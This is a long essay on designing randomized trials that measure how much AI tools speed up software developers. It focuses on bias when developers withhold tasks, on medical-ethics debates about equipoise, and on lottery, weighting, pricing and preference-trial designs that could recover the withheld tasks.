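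Developers decide separately whether to withhold each task. They have read the issue, know the code and may have used AI on something similar the week before. The forecasts in the early-2025 trial suggest that they have some idea of where AI will help, so their choices can cause more bias than a patient's refusal of randomization usually does.

The closest medical parallel may be a doctor who examines each patient and then recommends a treatment. King's review includes three heart disease trials in which doctors' judgements strongly influenced the treatment of patients who were not randomized.

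One of these trials compared bypass surgery with angioplasty, which widens a blocked artery from the inside, in patients with diabetes. Among randomized patients, those who had bypass surgery were less likely to die within five years. Among patients who were not randomized, the difference was small and not significant, even after the researchers adjusted for disease severity. This could happen if doctors were good at choosing the procedure that suited each patient, since both groups would then do well.

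In the second trial, which compared the same procedures, patients were less likely to die after bypass surgery if they had chosen it on a doctor's advice than if they had been randomly assigned to it. The difference remained after careful adjustment, and the researchers thought the doctors' selection might have been important. The third trial compared surgery with drugs and found similar survival whether or not patients had been randomized. Three trials are too few to be conclusive, but two suggest that expert selection can change results in ways that adjustment doesn't remove.

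In medical trials, patients who prefer the alternative may also refuse randomization, as well as those who prefer the treatment. Suppose a third of patients want the treatment, a third want the alternative and a third have no preference, and the treatment's average effects in these groups are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, respectively. The average effect across all patients is 0.1. If everyone with a preference refuses, the trial's estimate is still 0.1, because the average effect among those who refuse is also 0.1. If only the patients who want the treatment refuse, the estimate is zero.

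Task withholding is closer to the second case. Developers who are allowed to use AI can still choose not to, so they have no reason to withhold a task for fear of being assigned to the AI condition. Patients may join a trial to get a new drug that isn't freely available elsewhere, but developers can already use AI outside the trial, so those who want to use it on a task can withhold that task.

Finally, the medical reviews mostly concern averages over patients, in which each refuser counts once. Tasks vary far more in size, so one withheld task can matter more than all the submitted tasks combined.

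## When is it acceptable to withhold AI from a task that matters?

Forbidding AI on a task is usually acceptable if the developer has agreed to it and the main downside is extra hours of their own work. It is harder to justify if a delay would hurt people who never agreed to the trial, such as users waiting for a security fix. Medical ethicists have a similar debate about when doctors may let chance decide a patient's treatment. The usual condition is equipoise, or real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Ethicists disagree about who has to be uncertain, and some would drop the condition.

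### Whose uncertainty counts?

The law professor Charles Fried introduced equipoise into research ethics in his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) describes Fried's version as allowing a doctor to offer a patient a place in a trial only when the doctor is "genuinely uncertain as to the preferred treatment".

Fried believed that patients have a right to personal care, meaning care that their doctor chooses purely for their good. Some people defended randomized trials as fair because everyone has an equal chance of getting each treatment. Fried called this a confusion, as Dove explains in *Book review* (2017). He thought all participants made the same sacrifice, because the trial's design influenced their care. He insisted that patients must know about this influence and be free to refuse, but he did not conclude that trials were always wrong.

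In an uplift trial, the developer is both doctor and patient, because she judges the task and bears much of the loss. If she applied Fried's rule to each task, she would submit only those where she couldn't tell whether AI would help, and withhold every task with high expected uplift. If her judgement was good, the trial would find almost no uplift, however much AI helped with the rest of her work.

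The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) that hardly any trial could meet a standard like this. Researchers usually plan a trial because they already have some reason to favour the new treatment. Even if they start in equipoise, evenly balanced between the treatments, the first pair of results could tip them one way. One trial of breast cancer surgery ended because too few patients joined, and its investigators blamed this largely on their own lack of equipoise.

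Freedman instead proposed **clinical equipoise**, which requires that experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better, or soon will, and that the trial can settle the disagreement. A doctor can then randomize patients even if she strongly prefers one treatment and would want it for her own family, as long as she recognises that competent colleagues disagree with her. Freedman argued that a doctor's hunch has no ethical weight because good medicine depends on evidence that convinces the profession.

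But a doctor still has to decide about each patient. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* treats expert disagreement as enough for a committee to approve a trial, but its "clinical judgment principle" further protects individual patients. A commentary, *In the Literature* (2004), objects to combining the two tests. If the profession can't agree, a doctor who decides independently must rely on the kind of personal judgment that made Fried's test unreliable.

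In practice, doctors seem to apply both tests. *The intellectual challenges and emotional consequences of equipoise*, a study of recruitment in six trials, found that doctors were comfortable with equipoise in general but uneasy about particular patients, especially those who seemed only just to fit the trial. Developers may likewise support a trial in principle and still hold back an issue they have to fix that week.

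A third view is that the patient's own uncertainty matters most. Richard Lilford argued for this in a 2003 article subtitled "whose equipoise is it anyway?" Suppose surgery gives a slightly better chance of survival than drugs but has worse side effects. A patient who cares a lot about the side effects might find the two options equally good, even if her doctor would choose surgery.

Freedman had already rejected a similar proposal by Arthur Schafer. He thought a doctor who believes a treatment is worse for a patient, all things considered, shouldn't offer it, even if the patient would accept. Frankel, Sterne and colleagues (2003), in *Ethics of clinical trials from bayesian perspective*, worried instead that Lilford's approach, by acting on prior beliefs, would bring back the "in my clinical opinion" mindset that evidence-based medicine had displaced.

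### The case for dropping equipoise

In *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, Franklin Miller and Howard Brody (2007) argue that the debate rests on a mistake, because research is a different activity from medical care. A doctor who chose a patient's treatment by tossing a coin, without knowing which drug she was handing over, would not be giving ordinary care. Miller and Brody conclude that if trials that assign treatments this way are ethical, researchers can't have all the same duties as doctors.

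Miller and Brody split equipoise into two principles. The first is that a trial needs an honest null hypothesis, meaning a valuable question whose answer nobody knows yet. The second is that no participant should get a treatment that researchers know is inferior. Miller and Brody accept the first and reject the second. A placebo trial of a new antidepressant can meet the first principle but violate the second. Nobody may know whether the new drug works better than a placebo, but other antidepressants already work, so patients on the placebo get an inferior treatment.

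Researchers already impose some burdens that don't benefit participants, such as blood draws and spinal taps. Miller and Brody compare a placebo trial with a brain-imaging study of people with depression. Both leave people untreated for six weeks, yet defenders of equipoise may reject the trial and accept the imaging study.

Miller and Brody instead ask whether the study exploits its participants. The question must be worth answering, the design must be able to answer it, the risks must not be excessive, and participants must give informed consent. They admit that their account of exploitation needs more work. Another ethicist, Lynn Jansen, objects that taking this account seriously could lead to extreme measures such as drafting people into research. Miller and Brody reply that limits on exploitation restrict what researchers can do for the public good, so a valuable result can't justify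 an unacceptable risk to participants.

### What is still uncertain about AI?

In early 2025, most developers could not have met Fried's standard because they expected AI to save them time. The trial result was a slowdown, so their confidence was a poor reason to treat the question as settled, which supports Freedman's distrust of hunches.

It is less clear that the trial met Freedman's own standard, because experts in economics and machine learning also expected large time savings on average, and earlier studies had found them. A committee that looked only at those forecasts might have rejected the trial, whose results later contradicted them.

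But experts could still honestly disagree. Becker and colleagues note that there was relatively little research on highly skilled developers, so an expert could reasonably have doubted that AI would help people who had worked on the same project for years. The trial therefore probably met Freedman's standard, though we can't tell from average forecasts how much the experts disagreed.

By late 2026, AI agents can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. For many of these tasks, few experts would expect a developer to be faster without AI, and the main uncertainty is how much time AI saves. It may still be unclear whether AI helps at all when a maintainer knows the code very well or has to check every line.

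Freedman's test would probably rule out randomizing a task that everyone expects to go faster with AI. Miller and Brody's approach could allow it, because how much time AI saves can still be an open question. Whether AI makes researchers 1.5 or three times faster matters a great deal for forecasts of AI progress.

A developer who is unsure whether AI will speed up a task can still have a reason to withhold it from the trial. Suppose the task takes ten hours without AI, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will cut this to five hours and a 10% chance that it will add two. She expects the task to take 5.7 hours with AI, so she expects to lose 4.3 hours if AI is forbidden. If a fair coin flip decides whether she can use AI, she expects to lose half of that, about two hours, which she can avoid by withholding the task.

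### Does equipoise matter if the only loss is time?

There is a good case that Fried's rule doesn't apply to developers in uplift trials. The rule makes sense for patients because they are vulnerable and rely on their doctors to choose for them. Developers don't rely on METR to choose their tools, and they usually know more about the task than the researchers do. Paul Meier, whose view Freedman discusses, thought that most people would give up a modest expected gain to help researchers learn something valuable. That seems even more plausible when the gain is an hour of work saved rather than a better chance of recovery.

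Hourly pay can also make a developer indifferent between the two conditions. Suppose a task takes two hours with AI and five without, and the trial pays $50 an hour. Without AI, the developer works three more hours and earns another $150. She loses nothing if she values an hour of her time at $50, but loses the equivalent of $90 if she values it at $80. In Lilford's terms, the right hourly rate could put her in equipoise even if she is certain that AI is faster.

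The $50 an hour that METR paid developers in its late-2025 trial may not have made up for the unpleasantness of working without AI. If the developers understood the terms and could choose which tasks to submit, the arrangement was probably not exploitative, but it was a worse deal for some of them than for others.

Relying on people's willingness to give something up also has a practical problem. Freedman doubted that enough patients would be as generous as Meier hoped, especially among the very ill. Developers may be willing to give up AI on small tasks but much less willing on a 20-hour issue. The trial would then be ethical but miss the tasks where AI might save the most time.

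Even when pay covers the loss, researchers should have a real question. Asking someone to spend ten hours on a task that an agent could finish in one wastes their time if everyone already knows what the trial will find. Miller and Brody think a worthless question or a bad design can't justify even a minor inconvenience. It therefore seems reasonable to require a real question, but not to require that developers expect the task to take equally long with and without AI.

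### When someone else bears the cost

The argument from consent and pay is much weaker when other people bear the cost of a delay. Here are some examples.

| Task | Main loss if AI would have saved time | Who bears most of it | Can paying the developer make up for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine bug fix | Extra hours of work | The developer | Usually |
| Feature for a release this Friday | The feature misses the release | The project and its users | Only in part |
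| Fix for a serious security hole | Attackers have longer to use it | Users | No |
| Urgent repair to hospital software | Patients wait longer for a safe system | Patients and staff | No |
| Work on an employer's product | Extra wages and a later launch | The employer | No |

The harm from a delay depends on how close the deadline is, as well as on how long the delay lasts. Two extra hours of work may make no difference on Monday, but on Friday they may cause a feature to miss a release. A developer might reasonably submit a task early in the week and withhold the same task a few days later.

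Safety-critical work needs more care because a faster fix is not always safer. If AI introduces an error that the developer doesn't notice, forbidding AI could protect users. Freedman's standard is more useful here than for routine tasks, because experts may honestly disagree about whether allowing or forbidding AI is safer. But if they agree that AI would help the developer fix a dangerous fault sooner, it is hard to justify random assignment that could delay the fix.

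An employer can agree to slower work, but if the company runs the trial itself, employees may find it hard to say no, or may worry that a slow task will count against them. If they join an outside trial during working hours, they may be using the company's time without permission. Both the employer and the employee should therefore consent, and the employee should be able to withhold a task without having to justify it.

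Higher pay can do harm if it persuades a developer to submit an urgent task whose delay would mainly hurt users. Researchers could prevent this by excluding emergencies in advance. They could also let a developer start using AI if a delay becomes dangerous, while still counting the task in its original group. Frequent switching would reduce the measured effect, as in Zelen's design.

Developers assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a bigger problem in AI trials than in drug trials, because a developer can open a chatbot in seconds, while a patient usually can't get an experimental drug outside the trial. Some interviewees suggested an "amnesty" after the trial, so that participants could admit to using AI without a penalty and the researchers could exclude the affected data.

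### The parachute trial

If participants withhold every task that matters, a trial can be safe but almost useless. *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (Yeh et al., 2018), a satirical but real trial in the *BMJ*'s Christmas issue, randomly assigned people to jump from a plane or helicopter with either a parachute or an empty backpack. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury, because the aircraft were parked on the ground.

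The aircraft were parked on the ground. The average jump was from a height of 0.6 metres, and none of the parachutes opened.

The researchers first asked passengers on commercial flights whether they would take part at the plane's current height and speed. When recruitment went badly, they also asked friends, family and team members. They screened 92 people, of whom 64 declined and 5 were unsuitable. Most of the remaining 23 were investigators on the study. Twelve got a parachute and eleven a backpack, according to the main text and the flow diagram, but the table of participants' characteristics reverses these numbers.

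The trial was large enough to detect the benefit of a parachute. For a jump from 4,000 metres, the researchers assumed that 99% of people without a parachute would die or suffer a major injury, and that a parachute would reduce this risk by 95%. On those assumptions, 14 jumpers would have been enough.

Under the same assumptions, the bias from refusal could be large. A parachute would lower the risk by about 94 percentage points for the 69 people in the air and by nothing for the 23 on the ground. The average benefit across all 92 would be about 71 points, but the trial's estimate is zero.

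The people who jumped were similar in age, height, weight and fear of heights to those who didn't, so comparing these characteristics would not have revealed the problem. The important difference was the altitude of the aircraft. Similarly, the submitted and withheld tasks in an AI trial could come from the same developers and projects, and differ mainly in how much AI would help.

Parachutes help more on higher, more dangerous jumps, so leaving those jumps out of the parachute trial makes parachutes look less useful. In an AI trial, however, important programming tasks may gain more or less from AI than routine ones, so withholding them could bias the estimate in either direction.

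This also creates an ethical problem for the tasks that remain. Freedman's second condition is that a trial must be able to settle the disagreement that justified it. He criticised "fastidious" trials, whose conditions are so narrow that their results can't guide ordinary practice. If experts disagree about how much AI speeds up important research, a trial of minor bug fixes won't settle it, so under Freedman's condition that disagreement doesn't justify asking developers to work without AI.

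Yeh and colleagues suggest running trials before a treatment becomes routine, when more people are still uncertain about it. For AI, that period may be very short, because developers can start relying on a new model within weeks. Yeh and colleagues also recommend comparing participants with people who refuse to take part, and accept that strong beliefs may sometimes justify not running a randomized trial.

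Researchers can't solve task withholding by insisting that developers submit every task. Freedman thought that patients had every right to refuse, even for reasons the medical profession didn't share, and the case for letting developers withhold a task is stronger when other people could be harmed.

Suppose a maintainer has nine routine tasks that take two hours each, with or without AI. She also has to fix a security hole, which would take six hours without AI and two with it. If she submits the fix to the trial, there is an even chance that she will have to do it without AI, leaving her users exposed for another four hours, so she is right to withhold it. But the trial would then find no saving, even though AI would reduce the total time for her ten tasks by 17%, from 24 hours to 20.

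## Could a partly randomized design recover the withheld tasks?

A partly randomized design could recover many of the tasks that developers are reluctant to submit. Researchers would give these tasks a smaller chance of being assigned to the AI-disallowed condition, then correct for the unequal chances in the analysis. They can't measure AI's effect on tasks that developers refuse to submit if there is any chance of having to do them without AI. But if developers log those tasks, researchers can count them and work out how much they could change the result.

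Using a partly randomized design to recover withheld tasks is still a proposal. Such designs come from clinical trials of patients with treatment preferences, and the statistical methods are standard, but no published AI uplift trial seems to have applied the designs to tasks. None of the alternatives that METR listed in February 2026, after withholding had undermined its second trial, uses such a design.

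### Logging every task

In METR's trials, the record of a task began when the developer submitted it. A partly randomized trial would have to start earlier. The developer would list everything she plans to work on over the next two weeks, say, and write down for each task:

- what the task is, and what would count as finishing it
- how long she expects it to take with AI and without
- when it is due, and who would be harmed by a delay
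- whether she would do it at all if she didn't have AI.

After making her forecasts, she would go back through the list and decide, for each task, whether to accept an even chance of having to work without AI, a smaller chance, or no chance. If she refused any chance, she would give a reason. The forecasts come first because someone who has already decided to refuse a task may adjust her forecasts to justify it.

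With such a log, researchers would know what share of tasks and of hours is missing, which they couldn't learn from METR's survey. The reasons and deadlines would help them separate high-stakes tasks from tasks with high expected uplift. The last item on the list would identify many of the Cadillac tasks.

A developer can omit a task from a log as easily as from a submission list, so researchers would have to give her little reason to omit any. They could pay her for logging and let her refuse any task without penalty. On open-source projects, they could also compare the log with the public record. If a developer logged 40 tasks but completed 50 changes to the project, some of her work is probably missing from the log.

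Logging is also a burden. Five minutes of form-filling adds 4% to a two-hour task but a third to a 15-minute one. Many participants in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers reported survey fatigue, even though they took the survey only once. Coding agents make the problem worse, because a developer who notices a bug can set an agent to work on it faster than they can write the forecasts. Researchers could exempt very short tasks, or ask for logs only in randomly chosen weeks.

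### A smaller chance of working without AI

A participant who withholds a task when a fair coin flip decides whether they can use AI might submit it if the chance of having to work without AI were only one in five. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (Kaji, 2026) proposes lotteries of this kind for trials in which people don't always stick to their assigned treatment. Participants name the treatment they prefer. They are assigned to it with probability λ, and otherwise an ordinary lottery decides. If there are two conditions and λ is 0.6, the chance of being assigned to the preferred one is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

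Unequal chances bias the estimate if the analysis ignores them. Suppose a developer is willing to submit 60 tasks to a fair coin flip, and each takes two hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it. She is reluctant to submit another 25, which get the 80/20 lottery, and each of these takes ten hours without AI and seven with it. On average, the AI-disallowed group will contain 30 willing tasks and 5 reluctant ones, with a mean time of 3.1 hours. The AI-allowed group will contain 30 willing tasks and 20 reluctant ones, with a mean of 3.9 hours. AI therefore seems to make the work take 23% longer, although it speeds up every task.

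The remedy is to weight each task by the inverse of its chance of getting the condition it got. An AI-disallowed reluctant task counts as 1/0.2 = 5 tasks, and an AI-allowed one as 1/0.8 = 1.25. Willing tasks count as two each in either condition. Let N be the number of randomized tasks, Yᵢ the time that task i took, and qᵢ its chance of being AI-disallowed. Then

mean time without AI = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ/qᵢ, summed over the AI-disallowed tasks

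mean time with AI = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ/(1 − qᵢ), summed over the AI-allowed tasks.

Both groups now represent the same 60 willing and 25 reluctant tasks. The means are 4.4 hours without AI and 3.3 hours with it, so the estimate is correct: AI cuts total time by 24%. Researchers often use the same weighting in studies without randomization, but there they have to estimate each chance and may get it wrong, whereas here they set the chances themselves.

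### An example with 100 tasks

Now suppose the developer has 15 more tasks that she won't submit on any terms, which makes 100 in total. (The numbers are invented.)

| Tasks | Number | Chance of AI-disallowed | Average time saved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 60 | 50% | 10% |
| Reluctant | 25 | 20% | 30% |
| Refused | 15 | 0% | Unknown |

An ordinary trial would probably include only the willing tasks, and would find a saving of 10%. Adding the reluctant ones raises the average saving to (60 × 10% + 25 × 30%)/85, or 15.9%. The average over all 100 tasks is 13.5% if AI saves nothing on the refused tasks, and 27% if it saves 90% on them. It could be below 13.5% if AI slows her down on those tasks.

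These averages count every task equally. To get 15.9%, researchers can use the weights above on a per-task measure, or estimate the saving separately for each group and then average the results, weighted by group size. A regression like METR's that adds a marker for reluctant tasks but estimates a single effect of AI would instead give about 14.2%, because it gives more weight to groups that the lottery splits more evenly.

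### What the lottery costs in precision

The variance of an estimated difference between two conditions is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the chance that a task is assigned to the AI-disallowed condition, and is lowest when q is one half. The last column below shows what developers would gain in return for a higher variance. It applies the simple model from the discussion of METR's pay cut to an issue that a developer expects to take 20 hours without AI and two with it, at METR's later rate of $50 an hour.

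| Chance of AI-disallowed | Variance, compared with an even chance | Tasks needed to match 100 evenly split ones | She submits the issue if an extra hour costs her less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 | $61 |
| 20% | 1.56 | 156 | $78 |
| 10% | 2.78 | 278 | $106 |

The limit in the last column is w × (1 + T₁/(q(T₀ − T₁))), where w is the hourly pay and T₁ and T₀ are the expected hours with and without AI. It rises slowly because developers are paid by the hour, so a developer who is less likely to do the task without AI also expects to earn less.

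A smaller chance of AI-disallowed greatly reduces the bonus needed to persuade her. Suppose an extra hour costs her $80, and the researchers offer a bonus that she gets only if she has to work without AI. At a 50% chance, she would need $340 to submit the 20-hour issue. At a 20% chance, she would need only $40. This assumes she cares only about averages, but a 20% risk of losing half a week may worry her more than the average suggests.

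The loss of precision is serious in a small trial. Judging from the confidence interval in METR's early-2025 trial, log task times varied with a standard deviation of about 0.6 after adjusting for the forecasts. With that much noise, and only five of the 25 reluctant tasks done without AI, an estimated 30% saving on those 25 tasks would have a 95% interval from a 61% saving to a 26% slowdown. With 250 reluctant tasks, the interval would run from a 16% saving to a 42% saving. In the example's proportions, 250 reluctant tasks would require 850 randomized tasks, about as many as in METR's late-2025 trial. The intervals would be wider if tasks from the same developer tend to have similar results.

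Even a noisy estimate for the tasks developers are reluctant to submit is an improvement, because those tasks would otherwise be missing from the trial. The lottery is wasteful only for tasks that developers would have submitted at even odds.

### Would developers say which tasks they are reluctant about?

A developer who even slightly prefers using AI on every task is best off marking every task as reluctant, because doing so has no downside for her and lowers her chance of having to work without AI. This wouldn't bias the result, since the researchers would still know the assignment probabilities, but it would raise the variance by 56% across the whole trial. The label would also no longer distinguish strong reluctance from mild.

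Kaji's results explain why the lottery alone can't fix this. If naming a treatment raises a participant's chance of getting it, the participant does best to name their real favourite. But with three or more treatments, no lottery can reliably get participants to reveal how they rank the rest. In Kaji's model, people switch treatments after assignment if they want to badly enough, so two people with the same favourite can expect the same payoff from a lottery even if they rank the other treatments differently. In an AI trial, the favourite is nearly always AI, so researchers learn little from asking for it. They want to know how much the developer would mind losing AI.

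If a participant's answers had no consequences, she would have no reason to exaggerate, but also no reason to think carefully. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) makes this point about an experiment in which participants' stated preferences didn't affect their chance of getting each treatment, so no answer was better for them than any other.

One solution would be to ration the better odds of being allowed AI. Each developer could get three 80/20 lotteries in favor of AI for every ten tasks, and would presumably use them where losing AI would hurt most. The economist Yusuke Narita's "Experiment-as-Market" is a similar but more elaborate design. As Kaji describes it, participants' reported willingness to pay determines their chances in a pseudo-market. According to *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials*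 (2022), the design takes account of both preferences and treatment effects while keeping inferences about as robust as in an ordinary trial. However, a developer with five daunting tasks and only three of the better lotteries may still withhold the other two tasks.

Researchers would also need to make each task's lottery result permanent, so that a developer who loses can't delete the task and enter it again next week. Forecasts shouldn't affect the odds, because developers would then inflate their forecasts. Researchers shouldn't pay for accurate forecasts, because a developer who is ahead of their forecast could then earn more by slowing down.

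### The tasks that developers still refuse

The 15 refused tasks have zero chance of being AI-disallowed, and their weight would be 1/0. This violates positivity, so we can't estimate AI's effect on these tasks from the data alone. A larger trial wouldn't help, because it would only add more refused tasks that nobody does without AI.

Researchers can still follow these tasks with AI allowed, as clinical researchers do with patients who refuse randomization. They would learn how long the tasks take with AI and how that compares with the developer's forecast. Suppose she forecast that each refused task would take 20 hours without AI and two with it, and each actually takes four with it. Her two-hour forecast was half the actual time, but her 20-hour forecast remains untested because the tasks were not done without AI.

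The best available check on her forecast comes from the reluctant tasks that the lottery assigned to AI-disallowed. If those took 80% as long as she had forecast, the refused tasks might take 16 hours instead of 20, and AI would save 75% of the time on them. The table shows how the result changes if the refused tasks differ from these.

| Actual time without AI, as a share of the forecast | Hours without AI | Saving on refused tasks | Average saving over all 100 tasks |
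|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as for reluctant tasks | 16 | 75% | 24.8% |
| 40% | 8 | 50% | 21.0% |
| 20% | 4 | 0% | 13.5% |

The first row may be too optimistic. A developer refuses a task partly because she forecasts that it will take a long time without AI, so her refused tasks will include many of those whose time she overestimated most. For example, someone who forecasts 20 hours for a ten-hour task is more likely to want to refuse it than someone who forecasts five. But difficult tasks often take longer than forecast, and the refused tasks may be more difficult than the reluctant ones. Calibration on randomized tasks can't show which error is larger.

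Fewer refusals would narrow the possible range for the average time saved. Suppose the developer accepts a 10% chance of having AI disallowed on ten of the 15 refused tasks, and AI turns out to save 50% on those ten. If AI saves between 0% and 90% on the five tasks still missing, the average over all 100 must lie between 18.5% and 23%, a range a third as wide as before. But only about one of the ten tasks would be assigned to the AI-disallowed condition, so researchers would need many more such tasks to estimate the 50% with any confidence.

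Emergencies, such as urgent security fixes, should still stay out of the lottery. Researchers could exclude them from the target quantity before the trial and report afterward how many there were. The estimate would then cover only non-emergency work, and readers would know how many tasks it leaves out.

### Asking developers to name a price

Unlike a simple label, a price can show how strongly a developer feels about a task. In *Selective Trials* (2012), Sylvain Chassang, Gerard Padró i Miquel and Erik Snowberg formalized experiments that combine random assignment with incentives for participants to reveal how much they value a treatment. Participants choose from a menu that offers different chances of treatment at different prices. Economists have since used related methods to study water filters, efficient cookstoves and social media.

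In an AI trial, the researchers would pay developers to give up the treatment. In one version, the developer states the lowest bonus for which she would do a task without AI. The researchers then draw a random offer between $0 and $1,000. If the offer is at least as high as her minimum, she receives the offer and works without AI. Otherwise, she uses AI and gets no bonus.

She does best to state her true price because the price she states affects only whether she accepts an offer, not how much she gets. If her true price is $100 and she says $200, she will miss out on a $150 offer she would gladly have taken. If she says $50, she may have to give up AI for $75.

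Among tasks with the same price, chance alone determines which ones she does without AI, and the researchers know the odds. A task priced at $100 has a 90% chance of being AI-disallowed, and one priced at $540 has a 46% chance. The researchers can therefore weight the tasks as before and also check whether AI saves more time on higher-priced tasks. A task priced above $1,000 has no chance of being AI-disallowed, so positivity fails again.

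Prices would also help to separate stakes from expected uplift. The developer with the 20-hour issue loses $80 for each extra hour and earns $50 an hour from the trial. Working without AI takes her 18 more hours, at a net loss of $30 an hour, so she asks for $540. For an important fix on which she expects AI to save only two hours, she might ask for $400. That is $200 for each hour she expects to lose, which suggests she cares about something other than the hours. It could be the stakes, or she might just hate that kind of work, so the researchers would still need to ask her why.

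This design is expensive. If she accepts an offer on the 20-hour issue, it will average $770, and she will also earn $1,000 in hourly pay, so one task done without AI will cost an average of $1,770. The researchers could make high offers less often, but they would then get fewer observations of the tasks they most want to learn about.

METR has considered a version that covers all of a person's work. In its 2026 survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence. Nobody had to act on their answer, and some people gave figures above their entire estimated wage. METR estimated the wages by asking a Claude model to infer them from each person's employer and location. Employees also don't receive most of the value of their work, so the pay they would give up for AI may be far below its value to their employer.

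METR suggests that a future survey could actually take away respondents' AI access for a month with some probability, and could also ask employers for a price. If 200 people took part and each had a 5% chance of losing access, everyone would have a reason to answer carefully, but only about ten would lose it. Participants couldn't exempt a particular task from this risk, although they could put off some work until the month was over.

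Ten people would be far too few to measure AI's effect on output. The price of a month's access wouldn't measure how much faster AI makes people, because it would also reflect everything else they like about AI, including less tedious work.

### Randomizing the right to refuse

Researchers could also randomize when developers may refuse, as in two-stage clinical tr designs. *What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* analyses a version in which one group gets the treatment, another gets the control condition, and a third chooses between them.

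DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, used this design with about 4,500 customers of a pawnshop chain in Mexico City. One group got the usual loan with no scheduled payments, a second had to make three monthly payments, and a third could choose between the two. Requiring monthly payments cut borrowers' financial costs by 19% on average, but only 11% of those with a choice picked them. Borrowers who would have turned down monthly payments also saved money when required to make them, and there was no sign that those who would have chosen them gained more.

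So people's choices may not reveal where a treatment works best. Developers might likewise refuse to give up AI on tasks where it saves no more time than usual. But the pawnshop customers had little experience of the alternative contract. Developers use AI every day, so their choices may be better informed.

The design needs some changes to work for tasks. A developer in the AI-allowed condition can already choose whether to use AI, so offering her that choice again would add nothing. Researchers could instead randomize whether she may refuse the coin flip that decides if AI is allowed on a task. After she has logged her tasks, they could randomly split the list in half. She could refuse the coin flip for any task in one half, but every task in the other half would go through it.

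Suppose AI saves 22% on average on the half of the tasks she can't refuse to submit. In the other half, she submits 60% of the tasks, and AI saves 10% on those. The two halves contain similar tasks, so the saving on the kind of task she refuses must be (22% − 0.6 × 10%)/0.4, or 40%. Researchers could calculate this figure without relying on her forecasts. The estimate is sensitive to noise, because an error of 4 percentage points in the 22% becomes an error of 10 points in the 40%.

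The calculation requires AI to save a developer the same amount of time on a given task whether she chose to submit it or had to. DiTraglia and colleagues make a similar assumption, that being offered a choice affects borrowers only through the contract they end up with. The assumption could fail here if a developer resents a forced assignment and works more slowly.

Getting developers to accept the forced half would be harder. Many might refuse to continue, as women did in the trial of treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding, or might keep their most important tasks off the log. Emergencies would also have to be exempt, so some tasks would still be missing. Fewer tasks might be lost if the forced half used an 80/20 lottery instead of a 50/50 one.

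The subtraction works because there are only two options, submitting and refusing. It becomes harder if a trial compares several conditions, such as no AI, a chatbot and an agent, and developers can choose among them. The randomized half shows how long tasks take without AI, but not which of them developers would have insisted on doing with an agent.

de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, faced this problem in a study of partisan news with 7,298 respondents. They followed a protocol by Knox and colleagues, also from 2019. Everyone first said whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. After some unrelated questions, half of them got an article at random and the other half chose one. The second half showed how often people's choices matched what they had said, and the researchers used this to calculate how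 far mismatches could distort the results.

Suppose that, among tasks developers said they would do with an agent, those randomly assigned to no AI take ten hours on average. When developers are free to choose, they pick the agent for only 80% of such tasks, and those take five hours on average. Assume also that they never pick the agent for a task after saying they wouldn't. Then, if free to choose, developers would have changed their minds about a fifth of the tasks in the ten-hour average.

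If those tasks take from two to 20 hours without AI, the tasks on which developers really want an agent take between 7.5 and 12 hours, and the agent's speedup factor is between 1.5 and 2.4. If the two kinds of task differ by at most two hours, the speedup factor is between 1.92 and 2.08. Knox and colleagues call the assumed maximum difference the sensitivity parameter. Researchers can raise it until the range includes no effect, which shows how large the difference would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

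The news study measured opinions from 0 to 1, so the scale set the widest possible range. Task times have no natural maximum, so researchers would have to choose one. The bounds also cover only tasks that developers logged.

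## Do other study designs avoid the problem?

Researchers can stop participants from withholding tasks, but the alternatives introduce other biases. If researchers set the tasks, the result depends on which tasks they pick. If they randomize people instead of tasks, those who rely most on AI may refuse to take part. Studies based on surveys or transcripts don't require anyone to give up AI, but someone has to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Some of these biases are easier to measure than withholding.

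### Tasks that the researchers set

Fixed tasks prevent withholding because participants don't choose them. METR listed fixed tasks among its options in February 2026 and described them as a return to a simpler design.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with 573 consultants. They set the consultants data-science tasks outside their usual skills, and gave some of them ChatGPT and training in how to use it. Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group on three tasks, but lower than expert data scientists.

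The researchers themselves selected tasks that ChatGPT couldn't solve alone and that the consultants had not learned to do. AI might help more with tasks it can finish by itself, and less with work that people already do well. We therefore can't infer from this trial how much AI speeds up a consultant's ordinary work.

Paskov and colleagues heard similar worries when they interviewed 16 practitioners in the summer of 2025. Between them, the interviewees had worked on 16 uplift studies, with a median of 110 participants. One who was designing a cybersecurity study doubted that its lab environments were realistic enough, and asked who would care about the uplift if they weren't. Another warned that finding no uplift on one route to a goal doesn't rule it out on routes the study left out. Some suggested that organisations share libraries of standard tasks, so that each study could cover more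 tasks.

A single task is a weak basis for a general estimate. METR's pilot of November 2026 found a speedup factor of 1.8 for Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 on one task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. Suppose log savings vary across research tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4, the figure assumed earlier for a developer's tasks. Even a perfect measurement on one randomly chosen task would then be consistent with an average factor from 0.8 to 3.9. With 20 tasks, the range would be 1.5 to 2.1. METR also did not choose its task at random. It had good reason to pick this one, since a script's running time gives a clear score, but AI may be unusually good at tasks with clear scores.

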